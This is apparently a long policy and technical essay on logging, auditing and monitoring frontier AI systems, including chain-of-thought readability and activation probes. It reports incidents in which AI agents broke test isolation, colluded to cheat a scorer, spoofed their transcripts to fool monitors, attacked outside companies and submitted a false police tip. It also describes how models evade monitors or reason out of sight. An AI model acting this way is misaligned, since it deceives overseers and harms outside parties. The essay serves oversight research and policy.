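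In 1986 Cliff Stoll, an astronomer who managed computers at a laboratory in Berkeley, investigated a 75-cent accounting error and found an intruder. He attached monitors to the lines that remote users came in on and printed what the intruder typed. The intruder could switch off the computers' own records but couldn't see Stoll's, and tried to get into about 450 other machines while Stoll watched. By 1990 researchers had built software to monitor a whole local network, and commercial products followed. The added monitoring worked because the traffic had to cross a boundary. Someone still had to pay attention, and only five of the other sites contacted Stoll's team after detecting an attempted break-in.

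Comparisons with AI add further doubt. RAND compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and noted that people were already using such comparisons to justify proposals for governing AI. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* concludes that no single historical case is a perfect match and that it is more useful to compare several. Speed is an obvious difference. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to reach tools, in November 2024. About 15 months later, it had more than 70,000 potential servers, according to Bucknall and colleagues. The internet took roughly two decades to reach a similar number of computers.

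### What turns over in AI and what lasts

Developers update the models behind AI agents within months, as Bucknall and colleagues note. If newer models took over half of the remaining use of older ones every six months, a property built into every new model would cover 90% of use in about 20 months. If 1% of the remaining old buildings were replaced each year, a property built into every new building would take 229 years to reach the same share. A developer that serves its models from its own computers can also retire an old model for everybody at once. So a safety property missing from one model's weights can often wait for the next model, provided the first one can't do irreversible harm in the meantime.

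When models are replaced quickly, though, a model may be retired before people find many of its faults, and its successor may have different ones.

Training methods last longer than the models they produce. If a developer reuses the same data, rewards and tests, the next model may well have the same safety gap, much as Boeing could build new 737s whose flight recorders met only the 1957 rules. Replacing a model helps only if someone changes the method first, and a method is hard to change once many teams and tools depend on it.

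Released weights are even harder to retrofit, because nothing forces users to replace them. Most users will probably move to better models, but someone who wants to misuse a model can keep the old one for as long as it is good enough.

Agent protocols look most like caller ID and internet routing, because checking who sent a request is of little use until many independent parties support the check. MCP is already accumulating outdated mechanisms. In November 2025 its maintainers adopted a better way for programs to register with servers, but kept the older, error-prone one as a fallback for compatibility. The questions suggest putting identity and permission fields into such protocols early, then making ordinary requests depend on those fields so that they don't decay.

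Chips and data centres are replaced less often than models. Large cloud companies generally write off servers over about five or six years, and some servers run longer. If a safeguard needs a circuit that the chip lacks, a software update cannot add it. But a few companies design most advanced AI chips, so they could add a new feature to nearly all future ones. Buildings, power supplies and cabling last longest, so a separate monitoring network or a physical cut-off is probably cheapest to include during construction.

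Replacing a model quickly is an advantage except when it destroys evidence. If a developer deletes a retired model's weights before anyone investigates an accident, investigators cannot run the model again and have only the records that somebody chose to keep.

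## Logging in frontier AI

Almost everything an investigator would want to know about an AI system passes through a computer as text or numbers, so logging it mostly means not deleting it. A developer can start logging at any time, but the log won't cover what happened before then. This gap matters less if the missing information survives somewhere else.

| Record | If nobody kept it |
|---|---|
| Training data, and the order in which the model saw it | The files may survive, but web pages change, and the finished weights don't reveal the exact mix or order |
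| Checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) | Somebody would have to repeat the training run, and would probably get slightly different weights |
| Prompts and outputs | Lost, unless the user or a recipient has a copy |
| Reasoning text | Lost |
| Tool calls and their results | Partly recoverable from the other side, such as a website's own logs |
| Model version and settings | Often recoverable from release records, but of little use if the weights are gone |
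| The person or agent behind a request | Lost, unless the request carried an identity |
| Monitor alerts | Recoverable by running the monitor on stored transcripts, except for who saw the alert and what they did |

Reasoning text is the hardest to replace if it isn't logged. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the software usually picks each token at random from those the model rates as likely. If a second run had a 95% chance of picking the same token at each step, its chance of repeating a 200-token passage would be 0.95^200, or roughly 1 in 30,000. Running the model again can show how it tends to reason, but not what it wrote at the time of an accident.

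Often no single party has the whole record. A hospital that builds an agent on a developer's model can log the prompts, answers and tool calls, but usually not the full reasoning, because leading developers show customers only a summary. The developer has the reasoning but may not know what a tool did after the agent called it. Investigators can easily match the two logs if both include the same request number, which is simplest to add while a protocol is new.

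Alerts are the easiest item to do without, because a developer can add a monitor years late and still run it on every transcript in the log. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes running automated monitors over stored transcripts of recent internal tests to look for models that had broken out of their sandbox (a walled-off environment for testing). The monitors found no escapes to outside systems, but did find badly configured sandboxes that models had exploited.

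### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

An AI agent with a command line could erase records on its own machine, so its log should be on one it can't reach. The developer's own staff may also have reasons to change a record, and a hash chain makes such changes detectable. The software calculates a hash for each entry from the entry's text and the previous hash:

hash of entry n = H(text of entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

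In a hash-chained log, changing entry 500 changes its hash and every later one. Someone who controls the whole log could hide the change by recalculating those hashes, so the developer sends the latest hash to an outside party, say once an hour. At 32 bytes an hour, that is about 280 kilobytes a year, and the outsider learns nothing about the log's contents. The hash trees used in web certificate logs also make changes detectable, with shorter proofs.

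A hash protects a log entry only after the entry is written. If the entry was false from the start, or an event was never logged, the hashes will still verify. The best defence is a second record made somewhere else, like Cliff Stoll's printouts.

### Proving how a model was trained

A regulator may want to know whether a developer trained a model on stolen medical records, or how much computing the training used. The regulator can't reliably determine either from the finished weights. A model that recites a text was almost certainly trained on it, but a model may also be unable to recite some of the texts it was trained on.

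In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed a way to check a model's training history. The developer saves checkpoints and records which data it used between them. A verifier picks some of the intervals, loads the checkpoint at the start of each, repeats the training steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The two rarely match exactly because chips round numbers differently, so the verifier has to accept small discrepancies. Other researchers soon showed that a dishonest developer could exploit this tolerance to fake a history with much less computation than real training takes.

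A developer can fake a training history more easily after the run than during it. After the run, it knows the final weights and can try one false history after another until one passes verification. If it had to send an outsider a hash of each checkpoint and each batch of data during training, it would have to invent the false history as training went on, without knowing which intervals anyone would check.

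*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) adds that the developer should commit beforehand to the random numbers used in training, since a dishonest developer could otherwise choose them to hide something. It also describes a test based on a model's brief improvement on text it has just seen. If a checkpoint shows no such improvement on the batch that supposedly produced it, the developer probably trained on something else. The experiments used models far smaller than today's frontier models.

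Suppose a training run has 1,000 intervals and a verifier repeats 60 of them, chosen at random, using about 6% of the compute that training took. If the developer falsified 50 intervals, the chance of catching at least one is about 1 − 0.95^60, or 95%. If it falsified only one, the chance is 6%. Spot checks can therefore show that a declared run is broadly genuine, but they can easily miss a small amount of forbidden data.

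Storing the commitments costs almost nothing, since the hashes of 1,000 checkpoints would take up only 32 kilobytes. But a verifier also needs the checkpoints. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, so 1,000 checkpoints would take up 2,000 terabytes and cost about $40,000 a month to store at 2 cents a gigabyte. The verifier also needs the training software's working data, which can be several times larger. Even so, storage costs little compared with a frontier training run.

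### What investigators had after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that involve attacking software. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Their investigation, described in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is a good test of how useful AI logs are in practice.

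METR worked from about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning and 1.2 million entries from their message board. Most of the entries were fragments of about 6,000 files, and the board also held some 63,000 separate messages. METR could use these records to trace how the attack grew out of a joint effort to cheat ExploitGym's automatic scorer, and to see that agents recognised the attack as outside their task and joined in anyway. The second finding came from the reasoning text, and METR could hardly have reached it from a list of commands alone.

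Reading the records cost far more than keeping them. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so METR had AI agents do most of the analysis, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. If the average transcript had 5 million tokens at four bytes each, all 1,300 would take up 26 gigabytes and cost about 50 cents a month to store. The analysis was also unreliable. METR caught its agents making errors, expected that others remained, and could not rule out that the model had lied to it.

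The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times, so METR had to estimate when each action happened. It checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Most transcripts were also missing a little of the agent's activity, partly because restarting an agent's environment wiped its recent history. METR estimates that it had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. OpenAI's first batch contained about 285 transcripts, which the company had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. A simple search for the board's location later produced 1,196.

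Other entries were already false when they were logged, so a hash chain would have preserved them unchanged. Agents tried to fool the scorer, which they expected to read their transcripts. They worked out that the logs inside their environments were not the ones that counted. Some then broke out of those environments and replaced part of the software that ran their commands, so that the transcript showed one command while a different one ran. METR found such entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All of them were small, obvious tests, and the preparations were visible in the transcripts, but METR couldn't rule out subtler cases.

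METR also couldn't rule out that agents had edited the message board. Agents had administrator access to the machines running the board by July 19, and OpenAI copied it on July 20. Hourly hashes of the board, held by an outsider, would probably have shown whether it had been edited.

METR could not tell from the logs alone why the agents behaved as they did. It could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. The agreed scope also excluded the behaviour's origins in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations and search the training data for earlier incidents. They can do that only if the developer has kept the weights, the test environments and the data.

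### A false murder tip that nobody noticed for 72 days

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page with a form for tips about an unsolved murder. The model made up a sighting and submitted it. Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The company told the police on October 7, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

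Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several cases, including one in which a model sent a tip to the police. The records were good enough to establish what had happened once somebody read them. Anthropic could identify the model, quote its message and check its instructions, which prohibited logging in, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. The police hadn't known about the tip, which their system had marked as spam and never forwarded, but they found it in their own records, so the two sets of records confirmed each other. Some of the other cases involved websites run by US government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency involved and considers the real-world impact minimal.

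The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The log already contained the tip, so a fuller log would not have shortened the delay. Anthropic needed a monitor that would detect the submission. It has turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring detects such behaviour.

That same summer, Anthropic had learned how hard it is to search a large log. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The search missed a group of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered them in August while assembling transcripts for METR, and found a fourth case from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for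 signs of internet access. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and the review found no further cases of that severity. Anthropic had believed these cybersecurity tests were offline, so a record of the intended settings would have misled the searchers, who needed to know whether each test had actually reached the internet.

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, measured how well AI models find misbehaviour in human-labelled logs of agents. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the best of them caught nearly all the cheating and about 80% of the cases in which an agent hid its abilities. The same false-positive rate would produce about 460,000 false alarms in a search of 9.2 million transcripts. Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not yet suitable for tasks that require catching nearly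 every case.

### Legal duties in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act explicitly requires logging, but this requirement doesn't apply yet. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can spot risks and monitor how the systems work in use. High-risk systems include many used in employment, education, migration and biometrics, and safety components of some regulated products. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the organisation using the system to keep the logs they control for a suitable period, which must be at least six months unless other laws, such as those on data protection, provide otherwise.

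These duties were due to start in August 2026. In July the European Union postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products. Under Article 111, systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

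The amendment also clarified the scope of this exemption, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Under the European Commission's original proposal, selling one unit before the deadline would have exempted later units of the same type and model. The exemption will probably do less harm than the similar one for flight recorders on new 737s, because AI designs change more often, but it gives companies a reason to keep selling old designs. The postponement also gives them at least 16 more months to put exempt products on the market.

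Six months is a short time to keep a log. Anthropic found its January case in August, when a log kept for exactly six months would already have been deleted.

Neither the ExploitGym agents nor the model that sent the false tip was being used as a high-risk system, so Article 12 would not have covered them even if it had been in force. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents, but doesn't list the events they must log. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025. The July amendment also lets the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, order companies under its supervision to retain data, but such an order can preserve only data the company still has.

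California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries from tampering with or stealing weights, or from losing control of a model. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and the developer wasn't running a test designed to provoke it. The spoofed commands in the ExploitGym transcripts come close to that last category, but the false tip doesn't fit any category.

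New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, allows 72 hours to report an incident. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, counts New York's framework among those that California inspired and describes the aim of SB 53 as generating evidence for future policy. But both reporting deadlines start only when the developer knows of an incident. If the false tip had counted as an incident, the 72 days it went unnoticed would not have broken either deadline. Neither law specifies which events a developer must log, so a developer that logs few events may know of few incidents to report.

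### Reasons to record less

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and affairs, which makes logs of those conversations a target for theft and legal demands. In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had asked it to delete, because news publishers suing the company wanted evidence. Salt Typhoon's theft of wiretap records is another reason not to collect sensitive material in one place.

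Privacy is a strong argument against keeping logs of ordinary conversations, but a weak one against keeping logs of developers' own tests, which produced both the Hugging Face attack and the false tip. For customers' agents, a developer could keep the tool calls for longer than the rest of the conversation, since an agent acts on the outside world through its tools. It could also delete a conversation's text but keep a hash of the text combined with a random number that only the customer holds, which prevents anyone from identifying a short message by guessing. If the customer later produces a copy and the number, anyone can check that the copy is genuine, but this doesn't help if nobody kept a copy. Where a business customer's contract says the developer stores none of its data, the contract could reasonably require the customer to keep a log instead.

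Storage cost is a poor reason to discard text. A million agent runs a day, at 5 million tokens each, would produce 20 terabytes a day. Keeping six months of text would cost about $72,000 a month, at 2 cents per gigabyte per month. Generating the tokens would cost $5 million a day, even at just a dollar per million.

Recording the model's internal activity takes far more space than recording its text. If a model has 100 layers that each produce 10,000 numbers per token, at two bytes each, a full record needs 2 megabytes per token, half a million times as much as the text. A developer that keeps the exact transcript and the weights rarely needs to store these numbers, because it can run the text through the model again and get nearly the same ones.

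Developers also want to keep raw reasoning secret, partly because competitors could train their own models on it. METR could read the full reasoning in the transcripts it received from OpenAI, but OpenAI let it publish only 30 snippets and had it paraphrase others. This protected OpenAI's secrets without destroying any evidence, so developers can address confidentiality by restricting who reads the logs instead of no longer keeping them.

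Liability is a harder problem, because a log can become evidence against the company that keeps it. METR acknowledges that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outside investigators influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. As long as record-keeping and outside access remain mostly voluntary, the companies with the most to hide have the least reason to offer either, which is a strong argument for a legal minimum.

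## Monitoring the reasoning and internal activity of frontier models

A log can't prevent harm unless somebody reads it in time, so developers use monitors, programs that check an agent's work as it happens and can raise an alarm or block an action. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, explains that monitors can catch ordinary mistakes as well as unauthorised actions. Developers can add most monitors to a finished model. But the best evidence for monitors today is the reasoning a model writes in plain language before it acts, and whether that reasoning is readable depends largely on how the developer built the model.

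### Monitors that fit a finished model

The simplest monitors check only an agent's actions, meaning its tool calls and answers. These pass through ordinary software after leaving the model, so a developer can add a check there without changing the weights. A fixed rule can block an obviously dangerous command. For less obvious cases, developers usually have a second AI model review the agent's actions, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

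Actions can be ambiguous, though. An agent may use the same command to back up a customer database or to steal it. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., 2026), a UK AISI report, calls action monitoring a floor for oversight. It works where a harmful action is plainly incriminating but isn't sufficient elsewhere.

An activation probe uses evidence from inside the model. As a model processes each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that turns one such list into a score:

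score = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. To train the probe, the developer runs the finished model on examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe, records h for each, and adjusts w and b until the scores separate the two groups. This doesn't change the model. With 10,000 activations, each score takes about 10,000 multiplications. A model that uses 100 billion weights per token needs about ten million times as many, so a developer can run probes on everything with little extra compute.

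In 2024, Anthropic tried simple probes on "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to misbehave in response to a trigger. The probes could detect the triggering prompts even though their small training sets contained nothing specific to those models. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when models cheat to get a high score, and probes that detect it in real time. Goodfire's result is more encouraging because deliberately training a model to misbehave may make the signal unusually clean.

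Probes are also in commercial use. *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (Kramár et al., 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google has deployed probes based on this work. The main difficulty was that probes trained on short texts often failed on long ones. If a probe averages its scores over a 50,000-token document, a harmful passage of 50 tokens can move the average by at most a thousandth of the scoring range. Using the highest scores instead of the average largely fixed this. Pairing a probe with a reviewing model gave the best accuracy for the money.

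*AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, points out two limits of the Google work. Known jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) still succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method tested. The probes were built to catch misuse by people, so the results don't show how well probes would detect a model that misbehaves on its own.

A probe fits only the model it was trained on, because another model arranges its activations differently. Refitting one is easy if the developer still has the labelled examples. Access to the activations is a bigger obstacle. As *Rogue AI Agents* explains, a company that rents a model over the internet generally can't see its activations and has to trust the provider to check them. Anyone who holds an open-weight model can attach a probe to their own copy, but nobody can make the other holders do the same. One probe for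 risky tool use was right 90.3% of the time on a 20-billion-parameter model.

### OpenAI's layered system

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 29, 2026) describes how the company monitors its internal use of models. Layer 0 is a set of activation probes, layer 1 is a model that reviews the agent's work, layer 2 is an agent that investigates, and layer 3 is an automated investigation. People then respond to the findings.

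The layers run roughly from cheap to expensive, which lowers the total cost. Suppose agents take 10 million steps a day and a model can review each step for a cent. Reviewing everything would cost $100,000 a day. If probes pass on only the most suspicious 1%, the review costs $1,000 a day. But a harmful step the probes miss never reaches the reviewer. If three successive layers each flag 90% of the harmful steps that reach them and pass on only what they flag, 0.9³, or 73%, of harmful steps are flagged by all three.

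A developer with such a system therefore needs a way to find what its early layers miss. OpenAI audits samples of current internal traffic, has people try to defeat the monitors, and tests the monitors on simulated attacks and recordings of past incidents.

The Hugging Face attack in July 2026 shows the risk of adding a monitor late. In a report on the breach quoted in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), OpenAI says it believes its current monitor, which checks agents' written reasoning, would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got in. That monitor wasn't running at the time. The claim is plausible because the agents discussed the attack openly in their reasoning, although an incident is easier to catch once people know what to look for. OpenAI was able to add the monitor within months, but only because its models were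 still writing reasoning that a monitor could use.

### Why models write reasoning that people can read

Developers had models write out intermediate steps because it improved the answers, not as a safety feature, but the written reasoning turned out to be very useful for monitoring. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

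*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a test in which two OpenAI models looked for sabotage in records of agents' work, with the alarm set so that 1.5% of innocent records would trigger it. When the monitors saw both reasoning and actions, each caught 99% of the sabotage. When they saw only actions, GPT-5.5 caught 56% and the newer GPT-6 Astra caught 54%. On this test, using a more capable monitor didn't make up for the missing reasoning.

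Readable reasoning isn't entirely an accident. Nearly all frontier models use an architecture called the Transformer, in which the activations for each token pass upwards through a fixed stack of layers. A layer can use what lower layers computed, including for earlier tokens, but can't use anything from a layer above it. Results from the top of the stack get back to the bottom only when the model writes a token and then takes it as input. So after writing T tokens, roughly,

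longest chain of dependent steps = layers × (T + 1)

A Transformer with 100 layers and no written reasoning can perform at most about 100 calculation steps that each depend on the last. Writing 500 tokens of reasoning raises that limit to about 50,000. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) concludes that any sufficiently long chain of reasoning in a Transformer must pass through the written text at some point.

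Pretraining on human writing gives models a strong habit of using language in the ordinary way, and so far their reasoning has mostly remained intelligible. But a model could in principle give words private meanings that people can't understand. The benefit to monitors therefore depends on both the architecture and this habit, and developers can lose either.

### How readable reasoning can disappear

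A developer can change the architecture so that the model does more of its thinking in activations, which is often called latent reasoning. In recurrent depth, the model runs the same layers several times before it writes a token, so four passes through 100 layers allow about 400 dependent steps. In a more extreme design, the model could pass activations from one step to the next indefinitely, and even long reasoning would not have to appear as text.

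*Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a commentary on GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model uses a small amount of recurrent depth. OpenAI believes this has done little damage. But according to The Stack, a technology news site, the model's system card (its safety report) describes "a substantial decrease" in the monitorability of the model's reasoning. OpenAI attributes the decrease to the model being more capable. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* argues that capability probably doesn't explain the whole decrease, because it was larger than earlier trends suggested. Outsiders can't settle the question because they can't train a copy of Astra without recurrent depth and compare the two.

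Training can also make the text less useful for monitoring without any change in architecture. If a developer rewards reasoning that looks harmless, the model may learn to leave out the incriminating parts and carry on misbehaving. Developers also often reward short reasoning because every token costs money, and this training removes some steps that a monitor needs. A developer could easily miss this damage, since the answers may be as good as before.

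A model may also become capable enough to reason without writing out its steps. Researchers measure this by giving a model problems that it has to answer immediately, and they rate the problems by how long a skilled person would take to solve them. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on UK AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in those tests solved problems that would take about six minutes.

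*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reaches a similar figure with a wider range of tasks. It estimates that the task length at which Astra succeeds half the time is probably between 15 and 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. Using models released up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that this length would pass 7 minutes by 2028.

Their estimate is shaky because Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of their 37 sets of tasks, leaving too few hard ones to show where it begins to fail. To compensate, they added ten hypothetical sets, each requiring 2 to 96 hours of human work. Assuming Astra would fail them all cut the estimate on the short-answer tasks from 2.5 hours to 19 minutes.

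The forty-minute estimate is also for maths, and does not necessarily apply to plotting. Without written reasoning, Astra solved only 31% of the Sudoku puzzles and 15% of the KenKen puzzles (a similar number game), though most of them take people far less than forty minutes. The paper's estimate also falls to a minute or two if the model must succeed four times out of five instead of half the time. But an agent on a long task can do a little unwritten thinking at every step, and nobody has measured how much that adds up to.

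### The UK AI Security Institute's two reports

For their May 2026 report, Taylor and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profits and universities, and found more than twenty ways oversight could get worse. Their central conclusion was that current oversight depends on features of AI systems that nobody has guaranteed and that are likely to erode without intervention.

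Readable reasoning is one such feature, and another is that agents store their memories and send messages to each other as text. Future systems might store memories as lists of numbers, or keep changing their own weights as they work, and a monitor that reads text would then miss much of what an agent had learned. The experts disagreed about whether latent reasoning would replace readable reasoning. Each of these changes is therefore uncertain, but it would be surprising if none of them happened.

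The institute published its follow-up, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, on December 2. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties they had tracked in tests of unreleased models were weakening, some faster than they had expected. In simulated tests, recent models also evaded action-only monitors more often than earlier models did. This is worrying because the May report had named those monitors as the minimum safeguard, but the tests had models try to evade them and don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

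### What OpenAI found when it looked for causes

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 10, 2026) looks for the causes at each stage of development. The researchers used two indirect measures: how well a model solves problems without written reasoning, and how well it can follow instructions about what its reasoning should contain, called controllability. A model that controls its reasoning text well may also be able to keep things out of it.

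In one controllability test from an earlier study, *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*, a model has to reason about genetics without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed such instructions 2.7% of the time in its reasoning and 61.9% of the time in its final answers. That gap was reassuring, but it has since narrowed. GPT-6 Astra's system card, as quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, reports a rate of 60.9% for Astra's reasoning at around 1,000 tokens, compared with 16.1% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

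The middle column below gives the November study's findings. The last column is a judgement about how much choice each finding leaves a developer.

| Part of development | Effect on the two measures | What a developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Lower perplexity improves problem-solving without writing | Little, short of accepting a weaker model |
| Architecture | Some changes improve it too | Avoid those changes, before training begins |
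| Reinforcement learning | Can increase controllability | Change what the training rewards |
| Model-generated data | Can increase controllability | Choose or filter the data |

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 8 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Pretraining is designed to lower perplexity, so better pretraining will tend to reduce the need for written reasoning whatever else the developer does. OpenAI concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning, though it calls both measures imperfect.

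Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task, is a more hopeful case because its effect probably depends on training details that developers can change. The earlier study found that more of it made reasoning less controllable, while the November study found that it can make reasoning more controllable. The effect of model-generated data is harder to judge. If developers train each model on text from the last one, an unwanted behavior could persist long after the older models are gone.

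### Training readability back in

If training can make reasoning less informative, more training might reverse the damage. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) tested this by rewarding reasoning that helps predict what the model does next.

For each prompt, the model makes several attempts, each consisting of some reasoning and an output. The training software then calculates how likely each output is after its own reasoning, and how likely it is on average after the reasoning from all the attempts:

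reward = log P(output after its own reasoning) − log (average P(output after each attempt's reasoning))

The software also divides the result by the length of the output. Suppose one of four attempts ends in a one-token answer that has a probability of 80% after its own reasoning and 20% after the reasoning from each of the other three. The average is 35%, so the reward is log(0.8 ÷ 0.35), or about 0.83. If the answer were equally likely after all four, the reward would be zero because the reasoning would give no information about it.

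In the long run, this reward increases the mutual information between reasoning and output, which is how much reading the reasoning reduces a reader's uncertainty about the output. The training concentrates on the least informative attempts. It also penalises the model for changing which outputs follow from a given piece of reasoning, which discourages it from giving old words new private meanings. Neither the reward nor the penalty uses feedback from a monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy any particular monitor.

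In the main experiment, Anwar and colleagues first damaged an open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B, by rewarding it for short reasoning. Another model rated how complete and readable the reasoning was, on a scale from 0 to 4. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the average rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48. The repair then raised it to about 3.66.

| Test | Average loss recovered | Token savings kept |
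|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME (competition maths) | 23.6% | 72.5% |

On GPQA, the model regained over half of the performance it had lost, while its reasoning stayed much shorter than before the damage. It recovered less on the other two tests, which differ more from the questions used in the repair.

The researchers also repaired a small model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks without mentioning it. After the repair, a monitor caught 37.4% of the cheating, up from 1.4%, and the model cheated on 26.6% of attempts, down from 86.3%. Despite this large improvement, the monitor still missed most of the remaining cheating. Some of the improvement also came from the model behaving differently, which a developer would welcome, but monitoring itself is repaired only when the model describes the same behaviour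 more openly.

The method also improved monitoring of undamaged models. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, one monitor's accuracy at telling safe continuations from unsafe ones rose from 60.5% to 70.2% (guessing would score 50%), and a probe's accuracy rose from 71.4% to 80.2%. A developer can therefore make a model easier to monitor, even with tools it adds later.

In these experiments, the researchers deliberately created most of the problems, and the models were well below the frontier. We don't yet know whether the repair works on problems that arise naturally in stronger agents, or whether it survives further training. The repair can also lengthen a model's reasoning. In a test of ethical judgements, the reasoning roughly doubled in length, which gives a company that pays for every token a reason to train the model to shorten it again.

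A deeper limit is that the reward changes only what a model writes. The training may restore the habit of writing informative reasoning, but a model that could solve a hard problem without writing still can. If latent reasoning removed the need to write, only a different architecture would restore it, and for a large model that probably means a new pretraining run.

### Reading the inside of a model instead

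If models' written reasoning stops being useful for monitoring, monitors will have to rely more on activations. OpenAI is already investigating this, but one of its researchers, Tomek Korbak, said that monitoring through written reasoning "has no good substitute now", according to The Stack. A probe tests only for what its designers chose to look for, so it can't explain a plan that nobody anticipated, as written reasoning sometimes can.

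Interpretability researchers aim for that fuller explanation by working out what a network's internal parts do. Henry quotes a December 2025 passage in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote that most existing techniques struggled with large models working as agents over long chains of reasoning. He also found that METR's 91-page report on the July attack doesn't contain the word "activation". METR couldn't run the main model, so better interpretability tools wouldn't have helped it.

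The alternative is to build a model whose insides are easier to understand. In November 2025 OpenAI researchers reported training small language models with nearly all weights fixed at zero, which leaves few connections to trace. The part of the network responsible for a simple task was about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model of similar quality. But these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of the same ability, so nobody will build a frontier model this way soon.

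The choice between the two approaches is like the choice between adding checks to an old C program and rewriting it in Rust. Adding interpretability after training is an attempt to recover structure that the design never recorded, as SoftBound does with its table of bounds. A sparse model keeps that structure from the start, as Rust does. Rust became popular because it is about as fast as C. Sparse models are still far from matching the performance of ordinary models, so for now adding interpretability afterwards is the more practical investment.

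Developers can still make easier choices early. They can keep agents' memories and messages in text, avoid architectures that move long reasoning to where people can't read it, and measure readability throughout training so that they notice a decline before release. Taylor and colleagues recommend most of this. Competition discourages these choices because a developer that gives up a more efficient architecture bears the whole loss, while much of the benefit goes to the public, as with the networks that filter false source addresses. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* argues for rules, if necessary, to prevent a race to the bottom. Rules seem justified for architecture in particular, since it is the hardest of these choices to reverse.

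### Whether courts need readable reasoning

In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) add a legal reason to preserve readability, arguing that AI that can't be monitored undermines accountability. They note that the attack on Hugging Face wasn't isolated. Independent researchers discovered that OpenAI agents had also attacked RubyGems, a software service, in May.

The law often treats the same act differently depending on what someone knew and intended. Suppose an agent deletes a company's accounts. It may have misunderstood an ambiguous instruction, confused two folders, or tried to hide an earlier error. The customer might bear some of the blame in the first case, and the developer much more in the last. The command would be identical in all three cases, so a court might be able to distinguish them only by the agent's reasoning.

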